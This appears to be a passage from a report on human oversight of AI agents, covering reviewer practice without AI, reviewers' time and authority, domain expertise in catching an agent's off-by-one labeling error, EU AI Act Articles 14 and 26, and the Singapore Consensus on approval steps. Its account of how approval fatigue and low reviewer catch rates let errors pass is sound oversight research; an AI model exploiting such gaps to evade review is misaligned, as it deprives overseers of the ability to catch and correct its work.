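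One proposed remedy is for reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. A bank's reviewer might, for example, vet some clients personally each month. At half a day a week, this would take a tenth of a full-time reviewer's hours. No trial has established how much practice is enough.

### Time, authority and knowledge of the subject

Passi and Singh argue that an organisation should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and domain expertise to make a difference. Otherwise, reviewers risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

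Reviewers need time that the employer counts as part of the job, rather than informal review added to a full workload. They also need written rules on who has the authority to halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a second run or challenge a result before anyone relies on it, and they must be able to use these powers safely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system should not harm their careers when the employer measures people by how much work they complete. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar people from reviewing work whose approval benefits them.

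Domain expertise helps reviewers spot errors. In the biology laboratory, agents had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, because a walking fly moves them alternately. If the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong. This check could still miss an error. One programming language numbers items from zero and another from one, so an agent that moved data between them could shift every label by one frame. The plot would still look plausible, and only someone who knew to check for this would find the mistake.

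Other research suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no sign of automation bias, all of which gave experts tasks from their own field. Several of the studies that did find it used paid online workers with no stake in the answers. The experts may have done better because they knew more or because they cared more, and the comparison can't separate the two.

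### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article also requires a form of double reading for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

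Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that organises files in a shared folder would not.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

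Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires an organisation to test its overseers. A regulator could argue that "effectively" implies some evidence of performance, but a company could try to meet the training requirement with attendance certificates from a course on automation bias.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which is not law, reports that major agent platforms have independently adopted structured approval steps and that developers regard approval fatigue as a weakness. It advises developers to relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable, based on data about the agents' performance. Its guidance on oversight sets no corresponding measure of reviewers' performance, although an agent's apparent reliability depends on how many of its errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30 percent, an agent that makes ten errors will appear to have made three, and the company may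 relax its checks too soon.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation, but it is only a non-binding research proposal. EU law already requires baggage screeners to pass a test of reading X-ray images to be certified, pass again to renew their certificates, and train regularly in between.
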